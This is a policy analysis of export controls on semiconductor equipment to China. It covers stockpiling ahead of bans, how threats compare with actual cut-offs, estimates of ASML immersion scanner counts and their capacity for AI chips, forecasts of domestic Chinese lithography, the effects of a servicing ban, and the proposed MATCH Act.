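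A supplier may be willing to sell a buyer extra machines to stockpile before a ban. *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, a game-theoretic paper from the years after the 1970s oil embargo, finds that both producers and consumers gain from stockpiling in most of the cases it examines. The paper is about a cartel that wants high prices, but a company that sells more machines before a ban might gain in a similar way, while the government behind the ban loses leverage.

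Russia is the best-documented recent case of a sanctions target that had time to prepare. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Western governments imposed limited sanctions that also signalled what might follow. Itskhoki and Ribakova believe these probably helped dissuade Russia from advancing further that year, because it was not ready for additional financial sanctions. But they also think the warning gave Russia time to build an "economic fortress" before the much larger sanctions of 2022. *International Economic Sanctions* similarly concludes from cases going back to Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 that gradual escalation and weak enforcement let targets adapt instead of complying.

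There is also evidence that the threat of a ban can reduce supply before any ban is imposed. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, matched Russian customs records with the dates on which nine governments restricted particular exports. They compared shipments about to be sanctioned with all other shipments, and found that the threatened trade fell many months in advance. They estimate that escalation after April 2022 cost Russia almost $36 billion in imports over 2022 and 2023, about a month and a half of its normal imports. Two thirds of this loss was in goods that were at risk of sanctions but never sanctioned.

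Stockpiling alone would have raised imports, so something else must have outweighed it. A likely explanation is that exporters left the Russian market before they had to. Russia still prepared by importing more of the threatened goods through friendly countries before the sanctions.

Egorov and colleagues' result applies to only some of the sanctions. Governments imposed about 87% of the restrictions, counted by trade flow, in the first two months of the war, and imports of those goods had not fallen beforehand. In data on several decades of earlier sanctions, threats tended to increase trade with the target, possibly because both sides stocked up. A rush to buy seems more likely where sellers can legally deliver and do not fear for their reputation, as was true of many chip companies selling to China.

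A government can limit the rush to buy by putting a restriction into effect the day it publishes it, or by capping sales at their normal level until the restriction starts. Keeping the plan secret is harder if several countries have to agree. Egorov and colleagues note that governments often sanctioned the same products at different times, so once one had acted, traders could guess what the others would do. The Dutch rules on immersion machines came eight months after the first US controls, so Chinese buyers could have made a similar guess.

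An international agreement can also give a country time to prepare. A particular concern in the draft treaty's commentary is that a state could join, build up its own AI chip supply chain while a member, and then withdraw. A stockpile of chips loses its relative value within a few years, but chip factories could keep producing for many years.

### Threats and cut-offs

A government can threaten to close a chokepoint, or it can close it. A rational target gives in to a threat if the expected cost of the cut-off is greater than the cost of the concession. In the model, the expected cost is

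q · d · (T − P/u)

where q is now the target's estimate of the probability that the government will carry out the threat, and d is the damage in each year that the target has neither stored parts nor a substitute.

Suppose the target loses 10 for each year it goes without the parts (d = 10), the substitute takes three years, the stored parts last one year, and the target thinks the threat is 50% likely to be real (q = 0.5). It would go without parts for two years, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 10 × 2 = 10, and it would concede something worth 8 to it. If it stockpiles two years of parts, the expected loss falls to 5 and it refuses. It also refuses if its stockpile stays the same but q falls to 30%, which makes the expected loss 6.

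Reserves can affect negotiations even if nobody ever cuts off supply. *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources* (Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi, 1984) presents a model of oil reserves in which a country's ability to withstand an embargo influences the terms on which it buys.

Research on sanctions gives some support for threatening a cut-off rather than imposing one. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, uses game theory to argue that most successful coercion should end before anyone imposes sanctions, since a target that expects to give in would do better to give in before the damage starts. His statistical analysis of sanctions with economic or regulatory goals strongly supports this. Morgan (2025), in *Sanction threats*, likewise concludes that sanctions look much more useful when researchers also count threats.

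These findings do not mean that threatening a given target will work better than cutting it off. Governments mostly impose sanctions on targets that have already refused to yield, which makes imposed sanctions look weak. They may also make threats mainly when they expect to succeed. And the research covers many kinds of dispute, while a major power would lose far more by agreeing to limit its AI industry than by making most trade concessions.

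Leverage also depends on whether the target believes the threat. Timothy Peterson studied US sanction threats from 1971 to 2000 and, according to a summary by PoliSciData, found that targets were less likely to comply if the United States had recently backed down against another country. Carrying out a threat can therefore make later ones more effective, even if the target does not give in.

Once the cut-off has begun, the government can no longer use the damage already done as leverage. It can offer to restore supply, but that offer loses value as the substitute gets closer to being ready. In the example, renewed access is worth two years of avoided damage when the stored parts run out, and almost nothing just before the domestic machines arrive. The target also may not want to depend on the same supplier again after paying for a domestic industry.

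A threat avoids some of these drawbacks, but it also loses force over time. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) models countries that face economic pressure and can adopt policies to insulate themselves, though they give up some of the gains from trade. So a standing threat already makes the target give something up, but in return the target gets a larger stockpile or an earlier substitute. A government that wants concessions has to accept this because a secret threat cannot persuade anyone, but one that only wants to deny the target computing power gains nothing by giving notice.

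## Lithography machines and the limits of a ban on sales

Governments have restricted two generations of ASML's lithography machines, at very different moments. They kept EUV machines out of China from 2019, before any Chinese chipmaker owned one. They began to restrict immersion DUV machines only in 2023, when Chinese chipmakers already had a sizeable fleet, and they left the most widely used model on sale. China today has no known EUV machine in production, but it has imported about 300 immersion scanners that can print 7 nm chips. ("Scanner" is the trade's word for a modern lithography machine.)

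### An early ban and a late one

In 2019 the US government pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and no legal shipment has followed. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first commercial electronics made with EUV to 2019 as well. Chinese chipmakers had no EUV machines to keep running, spare parts to store or production experience to build on. In the fleet model, K was zero and stays at zero until China builds a machine or smuggles one in.

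The immersion restrictions came in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China |
| January 2023 | The US, the Netherlands and Japan informally agree to restrict some lithography machines |
| July 2023 | Japan's controls take effect |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and better models |
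| September 2024 | The Netherlands extends the requirement to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | The US restricts more machines, and software that adapts DUV machines for multipatterning |

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argue in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that the delay between the American rules of 2022 and the Dutch extension of 2024 gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile.

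Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan, two former US officials who favour a complete ban, published the most detailed estimate of Chinese purchases in September 2026 for the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, they estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so by this estimate the fabs took 70% and then 68% of them. Yearly imports fell by one machine after the Dutch authorities began licensing exports of the NXT:1980i.

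Mint's *US-China tech war* reports that ASML executives told investors in January 2024 that they expected no licences that year to sell the NXT:2000i and better models to China, and that the curbs would reduce sales there by 10% to 15%. Yet China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales by value in 2024. Stockpiling was one cause, but ASML has said that some of those deliveries were late orders from a period of supply shortages, as the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*. China's share of system sales had fallen to 14% by the second quarter of 2026.

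The NXT:1980i is the weakest of ASML's current immersion models for multipatterning, but it can line up layers printed on different machines to within 2.5 nm, which is precise enough. Brown and Khan say it can make the 7 nm processors in Huawei's Ascend accelerators as well as older types of high-bandwidth memory.

The remaining restrictions depend on who the buyer is. The House Select Committee on the CCP, in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that only particular Chinese companies were barred from buying advanced DUV machines. Testimony to Congress by the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) describes buyers getting machines for older kinds of chips, then storing them or moving them to advanced production lines. Brown and Khan add that a company can upgrade the original line, send important parts to a restricted fab, or send half-finished wafers back and forth so that two fabs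 share the work. Sending wafers between fabs would be especially hard for a licence officer to notice, because the machine never leaves the building it was sold to.

### How many machines China has

Published counts of lithography machines in China run from about 180 to more than a thousand, mainly because people count different things.

Brown and Khan count 343 immersion machines that Chinese-owned fabs imported from ASML between 2012 and early 2026: about 270 of the NXT:1980i, 28 of better models and 45 of older ones. The count leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China and includes any machines that owners have since retired or re-exported. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous lithography practitioner @lithos_graphein (2026) cites a similar estimate of 350, but for machines in operation rather than machines delivered.

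The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (2026) gives a much lower figure, about 180 DUV machines imported from 2021 to 2024. If those are immersion machines, the figure is consistent with the larger total of 343. Adding the 89 from 2025 makes 269, which leaves 74 for the years before 2021 and the first months of 2026.

The highest totals count every ASML system in the country, including dry DUV machines, which print without the layer of water used in immersion, and tools that measure and inspect wafers. Dry machines alone raise the totals considerably, since only 129 of the 374 DUV machines that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 used immersion.

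For AI chips, the most useful number is the 298 machines of the NXT:1980i type or better, but even that is uncertain. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody can reconstruct the CTS import figures from ASML's accounts, and that it is unclear how many of the machines are running. Some also belong to memory makers. AEI also arrives at 90 machines for 2024, but it does so by applying a 70% share to ASML's worldwide shipments, so its figure may not be independent confirmation.

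### What ninety scanners could print

Fedasiuk and Torres use the machines bought in 2024 for a rough estimate of China's capacity. The steps are easy to retrace:

1. Machines: 129 × 0.70 ≈ 90.
2. Passes per machine: a scanner of this type exposes 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At 275, running every hour of the year, it makes 275 × 8,760 ≈ 2.4 million passes.
3. Passes for all 90 machines: 90 × 2.4 million = 216 million a year.
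4. Passes per wafer: a 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each.
5. Yield: many of the resulting dies will not work.

AEI concludes that the 90 machines could support "several million" wafers a year. That figure depends heavily on the fourth step, for which Fedasiuk and Torres give no total. One extra pass on each of the dozen critical layers raises the number of passes per wafer from 80 to 92, which gives 2.3 million wafers. Three extra passes raise it to 116, which gives 1.9 million. Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Doubling the 80 passes to 160 would leave about 1.35 million wafers. But if only about 34 passes need an immersion scanner and cheaper dry machines can do the rest, the total rises to 6.4 million.

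A wafer has room for about 65 dies of 8 square centimetres, the size of the large accelerator in the earlier yield example. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimate that SMIC's 7 nm yield is 26%, against 90% at TSMC. At SMIC's yield, about 17 dies per wafer would be good. The 90 scanners could therefore produce about 23 million good dies a year from 1.35 million wafers, 14 times the 1.6 million that Huawei reportedly wants in 2026.

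Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C accelerators a year in a fab with enough other equipment. The steps above give a similar result. At 160 passes per wafer, one scanner would print 15,000 wafers a year with 255,000 good dies. Each 910C contains two dies, so this would be enough for about 127,000 accelerators.

No fab runs its scanners continuously, but halving the result to allow for downtime would still leave seven times what Huawei wants. Scanner time probably does not limit Huawei now. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even within China. The shortage must come largely from a lack of other chipmaking machines or memory, from poor yields, or from scanners being used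 for other products.

### Why Brown's model sounds so different

In an interview with ChinaTalk in October 2026, Brown said the same fleet was far too small. In his model, he assumes that China learns to make its own etching and deposition machines, so that lithography becomes the only limit. He also assumes that China moves all its immersion scanners to its most advanced fabs and uses them only for AI chips. Even then, he says, the existing machines would produce about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035.

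| | AEI | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | The 90 or so bought in 2024 | The whole fleet |
| Other equipment | Left out of the calculation | China makes its own |
| Compared with | Huawei's sales and plans for 2025 and 2026 | US output through 2035 |
| Result | Far more capacity than Huawei needs | About a tenth of US output |

The estimates differ mostly in what they compare China with. At 100,000 accelerators per scanner, the 270 NXT:1980i machines could support 27 million a year. For that to be a tenth of US output, the United States would have to produce the equivalent of 270 million a year. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria puts the present US stock at more than 30 million chips, measured in Nvidia H100s, which are somewhat more powerful than 910Cs. The United States would therefore have to produce about nine times that stock every year. A stock that kept tripling annually, as the world's did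 in 2025, would add that many chips in its third year. US production could still reach that level by 2035 even if growth slowed a great deal.

Brown's tenth is therefore an upper limit for China, and it depends on continued fast growth in the United States. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* summarises the CTS report as finding that, if exports stopped now, China could be making roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The two figures are compatible if the lower one is based on the more realistic assumption that many of China's scanners will keep making phone chips, memory and the other chips the country needs.

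Brown says that if China keeps importing 90 scanners a year, it could come close to US production within ten years, or even match it. Imports alone would raise China from a tenth of US output to about four tenths, because another 900 machines would make its modern fleet about four times as large. The rest would have to come from slower US growth or more chips per scanner. Brown's near-parity scenarios do assume that US production tapers off while China accelerates and prioritizes AI.

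A ban on immersion sales would hardly affect how many chips Huawei can make next year, because China already has more scanners than it can fully use for AI. The ban could make a large difference in the 2030s if China solves its other production problems by then but still cannot make enough scanners of its own.

### How long a home-made machine would take

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated when Chinese machines could replace ASML's. Its milestones require large-scale commercial chip production, at 7 nm for immersion machines and 5 nm for EUV machines, because a machine that prints a few working chips under controlled conditions may still be a decade away from use in a factory.

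The forecast uses ASML's history as a base rate in two ways. The industry method adds the time the technology took worldwide to the year China started. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion machines 30 years later, in 2018. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), for years China's leading lithography company, started in 2002, which gives 2032. The second method takes the 27 years from ASML's first DUV machine in 1991 to TSMC's 2018 production and adds them to 2011, the year of SMEE's first DUV machine, which gives 2038.

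The product method matches China's best prototype to the older ASML machine it most resembles. SMIC has been testing a 28 nm immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a company with ties to Huawei. The AI Futures Project considers it similar to ASML's machines of 2007. From that year, ASML took eight years to release the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC took 11 to reach commercial 7 nm production. Adding these intervals to 2025 gives a range of 2033 to 2036.

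| Milestone | Industry method | Product method |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | 2038–2044 | 2037–2039 |

For EUV, the industry method gives 23 years, from the founding of an American research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. The product method starts from a Chinese prototype that Reuters reported in December 2025. The Chinese government runs the prototype project with extensive help from Huawei, and former ASML employees work on it. The machine can apparently generate EUV light but has made no working chips. The AI Futures Project compares it to demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008.

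These ranges are less certain than they look, because they all rest on the history of one successful company, and choosing a different starting year for China moves the result by up to six years. China also knows which approaches failed and need not repeat them, such as ASML's attempt to use xenon before it settled on tin for its EUV light source. Chinese firms can recruit ASML's engineers, take apart its DUV machines and draw on a state fund with $48 billion to invest. But their suppliers have less experience than ASML's had, and Chinese companies provide less than 1% of the country's light-sensitive resists for DUV. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), suggests that China may not follow the route from DUV to EUV at all. One alternative, from Tsinghua University, would use a particle accelerator as the light source. It is at an early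 stage, and the AI Futures Project advises heavy scepticism.

Other forecasts vary widely around these dates. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines, along with EUV machines that would not yet be commercial. Brown does not expect adequate DUV production at scale until some time in the 2030s. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged in 2019 that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, a period that ends in 2029.

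China has started to produce immersion scanners, which is the strongest challenge to the later dates. A state-backed organisation in Shanghai has merged development teams from several companies and plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* names SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as the first customers. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* reports that the machines are slower and less reliable than ASML's and contain critical foreign parts, mostly from Japan.

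Twenty-five scanners in two years is few compared with the 179 that China imported over the previous two. If output doubled every year after 2027, it would reach 40 in 2028, 80 in 2029 and 160 in 2030, when it would overtake the present rate of imports. That projection is optimistic, and it does not show whether the machines can print 7 nm layers. Even if they cannot, they could still help, because a 28 nm scanner in an ordinary fab frees an ASML machine for an advanced fab.

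The AI Futures Project's standard may also be too strict for a country that is cut off. TSMC adopts a machine when it is profitable. SMIC already runs multipatterning at costs and yields that TSMC would probably reject, so it might accept a poor scanner years before that scanner is commercially competitive. The best early evidence would be how many wafers Chinese fabs process on domestic machines, and for which layers.

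### Parts, and a machine that may have reached China

A machine made in China is a full substitute only if foreign governments cannot stop its production by restricting parts. The new immersion scanners are not yet full substitutes, since Japan could withhold parts they need. The EUV prototype depends even more on foreign parts. Its builders took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand through intermediaries that hid the buyer. They also used parts from Nikon and Canon. These sources may provide enough parts for research, but hardly enough to build dozens of machines a year.

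ASML tries to control the supply of parts itself. Its contracts bar its main suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. The German optics company Zeiss keeps its EUV work in a subsidiary that supplies only ASML, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the Californian company that makes its light sources. Because Cymer's parts are American, the US government could also act alone through the foreign direct product rule. AEI recommends using the rule only if diplomacy fails.

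Fedasiuk and Torres want export controls on important components as well as complete machines, to stop buyers from importing a scanner in pieces. They give priority to complete machines because assembling one from parts is much harder than buying it. Tom's Hardware mentions that buyers could get around a ban more easily with older NXT:1980Di machines, which are readily available second-hand. A ban that applied only to ASML would not stop those sales.

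In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence. Gilli and colleagues argue that the benefit to China would be limited even if the suspicion were correct. Engineers could learn how components work and see some of ASML's design choices, but they would not acquire its experience of making all the subsystems work together, its supplier relationships, or its ability to maintain the machine. The larger worry may be enforcement, because if even an EUV machine could go missing, officials would have less reason to trust their records for anything smaller.

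### Do bans speed up substitution?

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in early 2023 that China would develop its own lithography machines if it could not buy ASML's. ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument makes sense. New scanners improve when engineers run them in a real fab and fix what goes wrong. A chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to accept the losses from running an unproven machine. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that domestic lithography machines were "only theoretically usable" and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab.

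Some of what happened after the controls fits ASML's prediction. Huawei began supporting Chinese toolmakers after Washington cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Yuliangsheng's parent company dates from 2021 and Yuliangsheng from 2022. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines have sold far more since foreign governments restricted exports of these machines to China.

The main historical reply, made in CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, is that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. SMEE started 17 years before the EUV ban, and the government made domestic EUV a goal in 2015. This shows that China would have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls, but not that it would have tried as hard. The paper itself notes that China's third state chip fund gave priority to chipmaking equipment after the United States tightened its controls.

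CNAS (2025) calls the EUV ban remarkably successful and notes that it pushed China into years of expensive reverse engineering and development. On this view, the greater effort is a burden on China rather than a failure of the policy, as long as it produces few machines. *China Faces ‘Critical Chokepoint’ in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says* (Fang, 2025) cites a CSET report that found little progress in Chinese lithography over five years despite government support. But the machines take longer than five years to develop, so the effort that began around 2021 would barely have shown results.

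Comparing China's lag behind ASML before and after the restrictions gives a rough test of whether bans speed up Chinese development. SMEE sold its first DUV machine in 2011, 20 years after ASML. The AI Futures Project's matching of Chinese prototypes to ASML machines puts the 2025 immersion prototype 18 years behind and the EUV prototype 17 to 19 years behind. If bans greatly accelerated development, China might be expected to catch up faster in EUV machines, which it could not buy, than in immersion machines, which it could, but there is no clear sign of that. However, EUV is also harder, the matches are a matter of judgement, and prototypes are unreliable evidence. For example, SMEE built a more advanced dry DUV prototype in 2011, only 13 years after ASML's first commercial machine of that kind, but has sold practically none since.

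*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) finds that Chinese toolmakers are advancing much faster in etching and deposition than in lithography. Restrictions may have helped them in etching and deposition, but those machines are also easier to copy, so comparing types of machine doesn't isolate the effect of restrictions.

Better evidence would come from Chinese fabs. If a complete ban on immersion sales led SMIC to run domestic scanners on its critical layers, after using them only for testing or easy layers, that would support ASML's view. If SMIC worked its existing ASML machines harder and domestic output stayed on its earlier path, CSIS and CNAS would have the better case. Any comparison should start from the plans China made before the ban. Those plans already included about 20 scanners for 2027, when China could still import the NXT:1980i. The threat of a ban may already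 have caused much of the acceleration, so imposing one might add less.

A ban could leave China with fewer scanners even if it greatly sped up China's own production. Suppose that China could produce 90 good scanners a year from 2035 without a ban, and from 2032 with one. Without the ban, it would import 720 machines from 2027 to 2034. With the ban, it would make 270 of its own by the end of 2034, leaving it 450 short, which is more than its whole present fleet.

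For a government that wants to deny China computing power, keeping those machines out of China could easily justify the earlier competition. A government that wants visibility or the ability to set conditions would lose more, because China would need something from ASML for three fewer years.

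## Maintenance and spare parts for machines already in China

A sales ban does not stop Chinese-owned fabs from using the roughly 340 immersion scanners they have already imported. ASML still repairs these machines and supplies parts and software for them, so a government could try to degrade the fleet by forbidding that work. In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing the MATCH Act, which would require American permission for servicing in China's main fabs. Estimates of how long the scanners would last without ASML differ widely and rest on very little data.

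### What servicing a scanner involves

A scanner exposes four or five wafers a minute and has to align each pattern with the layer below to within a few nanometres. Its light source, lens, sensors and moving stages all drift or wear, so engineers keep measuring and correcting the errors, which ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes as constant work. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace parts.

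The light source of an immersion scanner is an excimer laser, which makes ultraviolet light by sending electrical pulses through a mixture of gases. The laser eventually wears out, and an ASML engineer replaces it with a new one, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan.

Software updates also improve scanners. *Lithography*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous industry veteran Lithos Graphien, credits software with many of the improvements in overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner lines up one layer with the next. Some updates improved the correction algorithm, and others added a way to take more measurements. ASML can install such updates remotely.

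Sources disagree on how much of this work a Chinese fab could do alone. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance its scanners need. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese engineers could do most of it. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers in China, often through local subcontractors, and these engineers would still live there if the companies left. The fabs could then employ them directly, probably at higher pay. Some specialised jobs, however, require engineers from the Netherlands or elsewhere.

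Parts are harder to replace than labour. Beijing RSLaser might supply light sources, and ChinaTalk reports a thriving trade in unauthorised parts based on leaked designs, but a copied part may fit and still perform worse than the original. Nobody in China is known to make lenses as good as those ASML gets from Zeiss in Germany.

A fab can also accept slower production to make up for a scanner's declining precision. Hardwareluxx's *Warum ein ASML-Serviceverbot China helfen könnte* (*Why a ban on ASML servicing could help China*) explains that extra measurements improve alignment, and that a fab can strip and re-expose a wafer if the pattern is off. Both take up scanner time, so a poorly maintained scanner would probably print fewer good wafers for a while before it stopped working.

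Buying a replacement from another manufacturer would only partly solve the problem. Each scanner has its own small optical and mechanical errors, and layers printed on different machines have to line up. Hardwareluxx notes that Nikon's immersion scanners can compete with ASML's when used alone, but are difficult to match with ASML machines on the same production line. The same difficulty would apply to a Chinese scanner.

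### What the rules allow now

In October 2022, the United States barred its toolmakers from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, but the Netherlands and Japan did not follow. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in fabs known to make advanced chips, even models they can no longer sell there.

Lithos Graphien explains that Dutch licences cover physical goods but not technical services. An ASML engineer can therefore visit a Chinese fab and adjust a scanner without a licence, but sending spare parts for a restricted model may require one. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's licences for these parts expire at the end of the year. Whether or not those licences expired, CNAS found ASML still actively servicing machines in China in December 2025.

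Parts would be hard to control without ASML's cooperation. Lithos Graphien points out that restricted and unrestricted scanners use mostly the same spare parts, so a fab could order a part for one machine and fit it to another. ASML can prevent this as long as it monitors each machine and its engineers do the repairs. If a law stopped those engineers from working on the machines, officials would lose their best way to check where the remaining parts go.

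### Forecasts of decline without service

In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC's more advanced scanners might be inoperable by 2025. ASML kept servicing them, so that forecast was never properly tested. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, predicted that yields would decline within 12 to 18 months of a cut-off, but gave no source for that figure.

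| Source | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware (2024) | Restricted scanners may be inoperable by 2025 | General need for service and parts |
| Lithos Graphien (2024) | Scanners run for months without maintenance and much longer before needing a part | Decades in the lithography industry |
| CNAS (2025) | Fleet significantly degraded in a year | One unnamed expert, who says ASML must service its machines about every six months |
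| ChinaTalk (2026) | All the tools inoperable within a year | Unnamed experts, whom the article itself doubts |
| IO+ (2026) | Yields decline within 12 to 18 months | None given |
| Hardwareluxx (2026) | No immediate stop | Trained staff, maintenance procedures and stored parts in Chinese fabs |

None of these forecasts cites records of how often scanners break down or which parts fail. They also predict different things, either inoperable machines or declining yields, and a fab with declining yields can keep producing chips for a long time. Lithos Graphien agrees that every scanner will eventually become useless if its owner cannot get spare parts, but does not say when. The Dutch licences for parts were due to lapse at the end of 2024, and the article expected the restricted scanners to keep working until well into 2025 and perhaps longer.

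ASML services a machine every six months to keep it in top condition, but that interval doesn't show what would happen if a visit were late or a Chinese engineer did the work instead. CNAS's conclusion that the fleet would degrade within a year depends on its claim that only ASML can do this maintenance.

Scanners clearly do not wear out quickly. The best available figure is ASML's estimate that about 95% of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If ASML had sold the same number every year, that would imply a loss rate of about 0.3% a year. Its sales have grown, so its machines are younger on average than this assumes, and the true rate is probably higher, but still below 1%.

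But this is the loss rate with ASML's help. It could be low because breakdowns are rare, or because they are common and ASML repairs nearly all of them. If they are common, losing ASML could be very damaging. An outside estimate of the damage would need the fabs' breakdown records and the size of their parts stockpiles.

### How many scanners AI chips need

China could lose most of its scanners before AI chip production had to fall. Huawei's reported goal of 1.6 million dies in 2026 requires about 13 scanners running half the time, by the same calculation used for the capacity of the 90 scanners bought in 2024. China has imported 298 scanners at least as good as the NXT:1980i. If half of the remaining machines failed for good each year, a drastic decline, 19 would be left after four years and nine after five.

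A service ban might take more than four years to cut Huawei's output below its present level, assuming that the surviving scanners stay precise and that China gives AI chips priority over phones, memory and cars. China would not want to keep those priorities for long, and it also wants to make far more AI chips than it does now. A service ban could therefore limit growth well before it reduced current production.

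But scanners may not be the first machines to run short, since a fab also needs etching, deposition and inspection tools. A ban that also covered Tokyo Electron could stop production while many scanners still worked, unless Chinese toolmakers filled the gap.

### What happened in earlier cut-offs

In October 2018 the United States put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory maker, on the Entity List. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers while Jinhua was still preparing its first plant for production, and the plant did not begin volume production as planned. A new fab depends heavily on toolmakers to install machines and get them working together. Fabs that have run the same scanners for years need less of this help, so losing it would probably hurt SMIC less than it hurt Jinhua.

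The American withdrawal of October 2022 is a better comparison. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA stopped supporting advanced fabs, and their engineers left the memory maker YMTC. ASML also told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers, but its other staff could continue. Four years later, Chinese fabs are still making advanced chips, and SMIC has moved from 7 nm to its denser N+3 process.

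SMIC may have managed this partly because the cut-off was incomplete. ASML and Tokyo Electron stayed, and American companies kept selling to less advanced fabs. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, so the country had many American machines and parts that could end up in a restricted fab. Chinese toolmakers also increased their share of tool sales in China, from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, a reprint from The Economist.

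Russia, whose chip industry is much smaller than China's, may be getting spare parts for older ASML scanners despite sanctions, though the evidence is thin. A reader commenting on Lithos Graphien's article says the parts apparently reach Russia mostly through China. The reader links to a September 2024 NL Times report about Russia using old ASML machines to make chips for weapons.

Owners of complex machines can adapt to losing the manufacturer's support, as Russian airlines did with their Western-built aircraft. In March 2022, Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying them with parts and technical support. Most of the fleet kept flying, although many observers had expected much of it to be grounded soon. Airlines imported parts through third countries, stripped some aircraft to repair others and did more maintenance themselves. Passenger numbers fell in 2022 but had recovered to about their pre-war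 level by 2024.

Chinese fabs could copy all three methods, but they would find it harder to buy parts abroad. Thousands of Boeing and Airbus jets of the same types fly worldwide, and independent dealers trade in their parts. There are far fewer immersion scanners, and ASML is closely involved in maintaining them. A worn aircraft can also be safe to fly without performing like new, but a scanner whose alignment is off by a few nanometres may be useless for advanced chips.

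### The MATCH Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, introduced on 2 April, is meant to bring Dutch and Japanese controls into line with American ones. It covers every immersion DUV machine, however precise, and certain etching and deposition tools, including cryogenic etchers, which work at very low temperatures.

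*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a summary from the office of Rep. Baumgartner, the House bill's lead sponsor, lists five companies whose fabs would face the strictest controls: SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The controls would apply to all of these companies' fabs, including those that make ordinary chips for cars and household goods. The House bill also covers any other Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips, as well as Chinese toolmakers.

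The bill defines servicing so broadly that a phone call about a misaligned scanner would probably count. The definition includes installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on best practice, whether in person or remote.

The act would work in stages:

1. Officials list the equipment and fabs that the controls should cover.
2. They ask allies that make such equipment to adopt equivalent controls.
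3. At the deadline, they tell Congress which allies have done so.
4. For the others, the Commerce Department extends American controls to their products.
5. It can lift these controls if the ally later adopts its own.

In the fourth stage, the Commerce Department could claim authority over foreign machines with any American content, or restrict the use of American components in them, such as the light sources ASML gets from Cymer. According to ChinaTalk, a company that defied the rules could be fined, have its assets seized or lose access to American technology.

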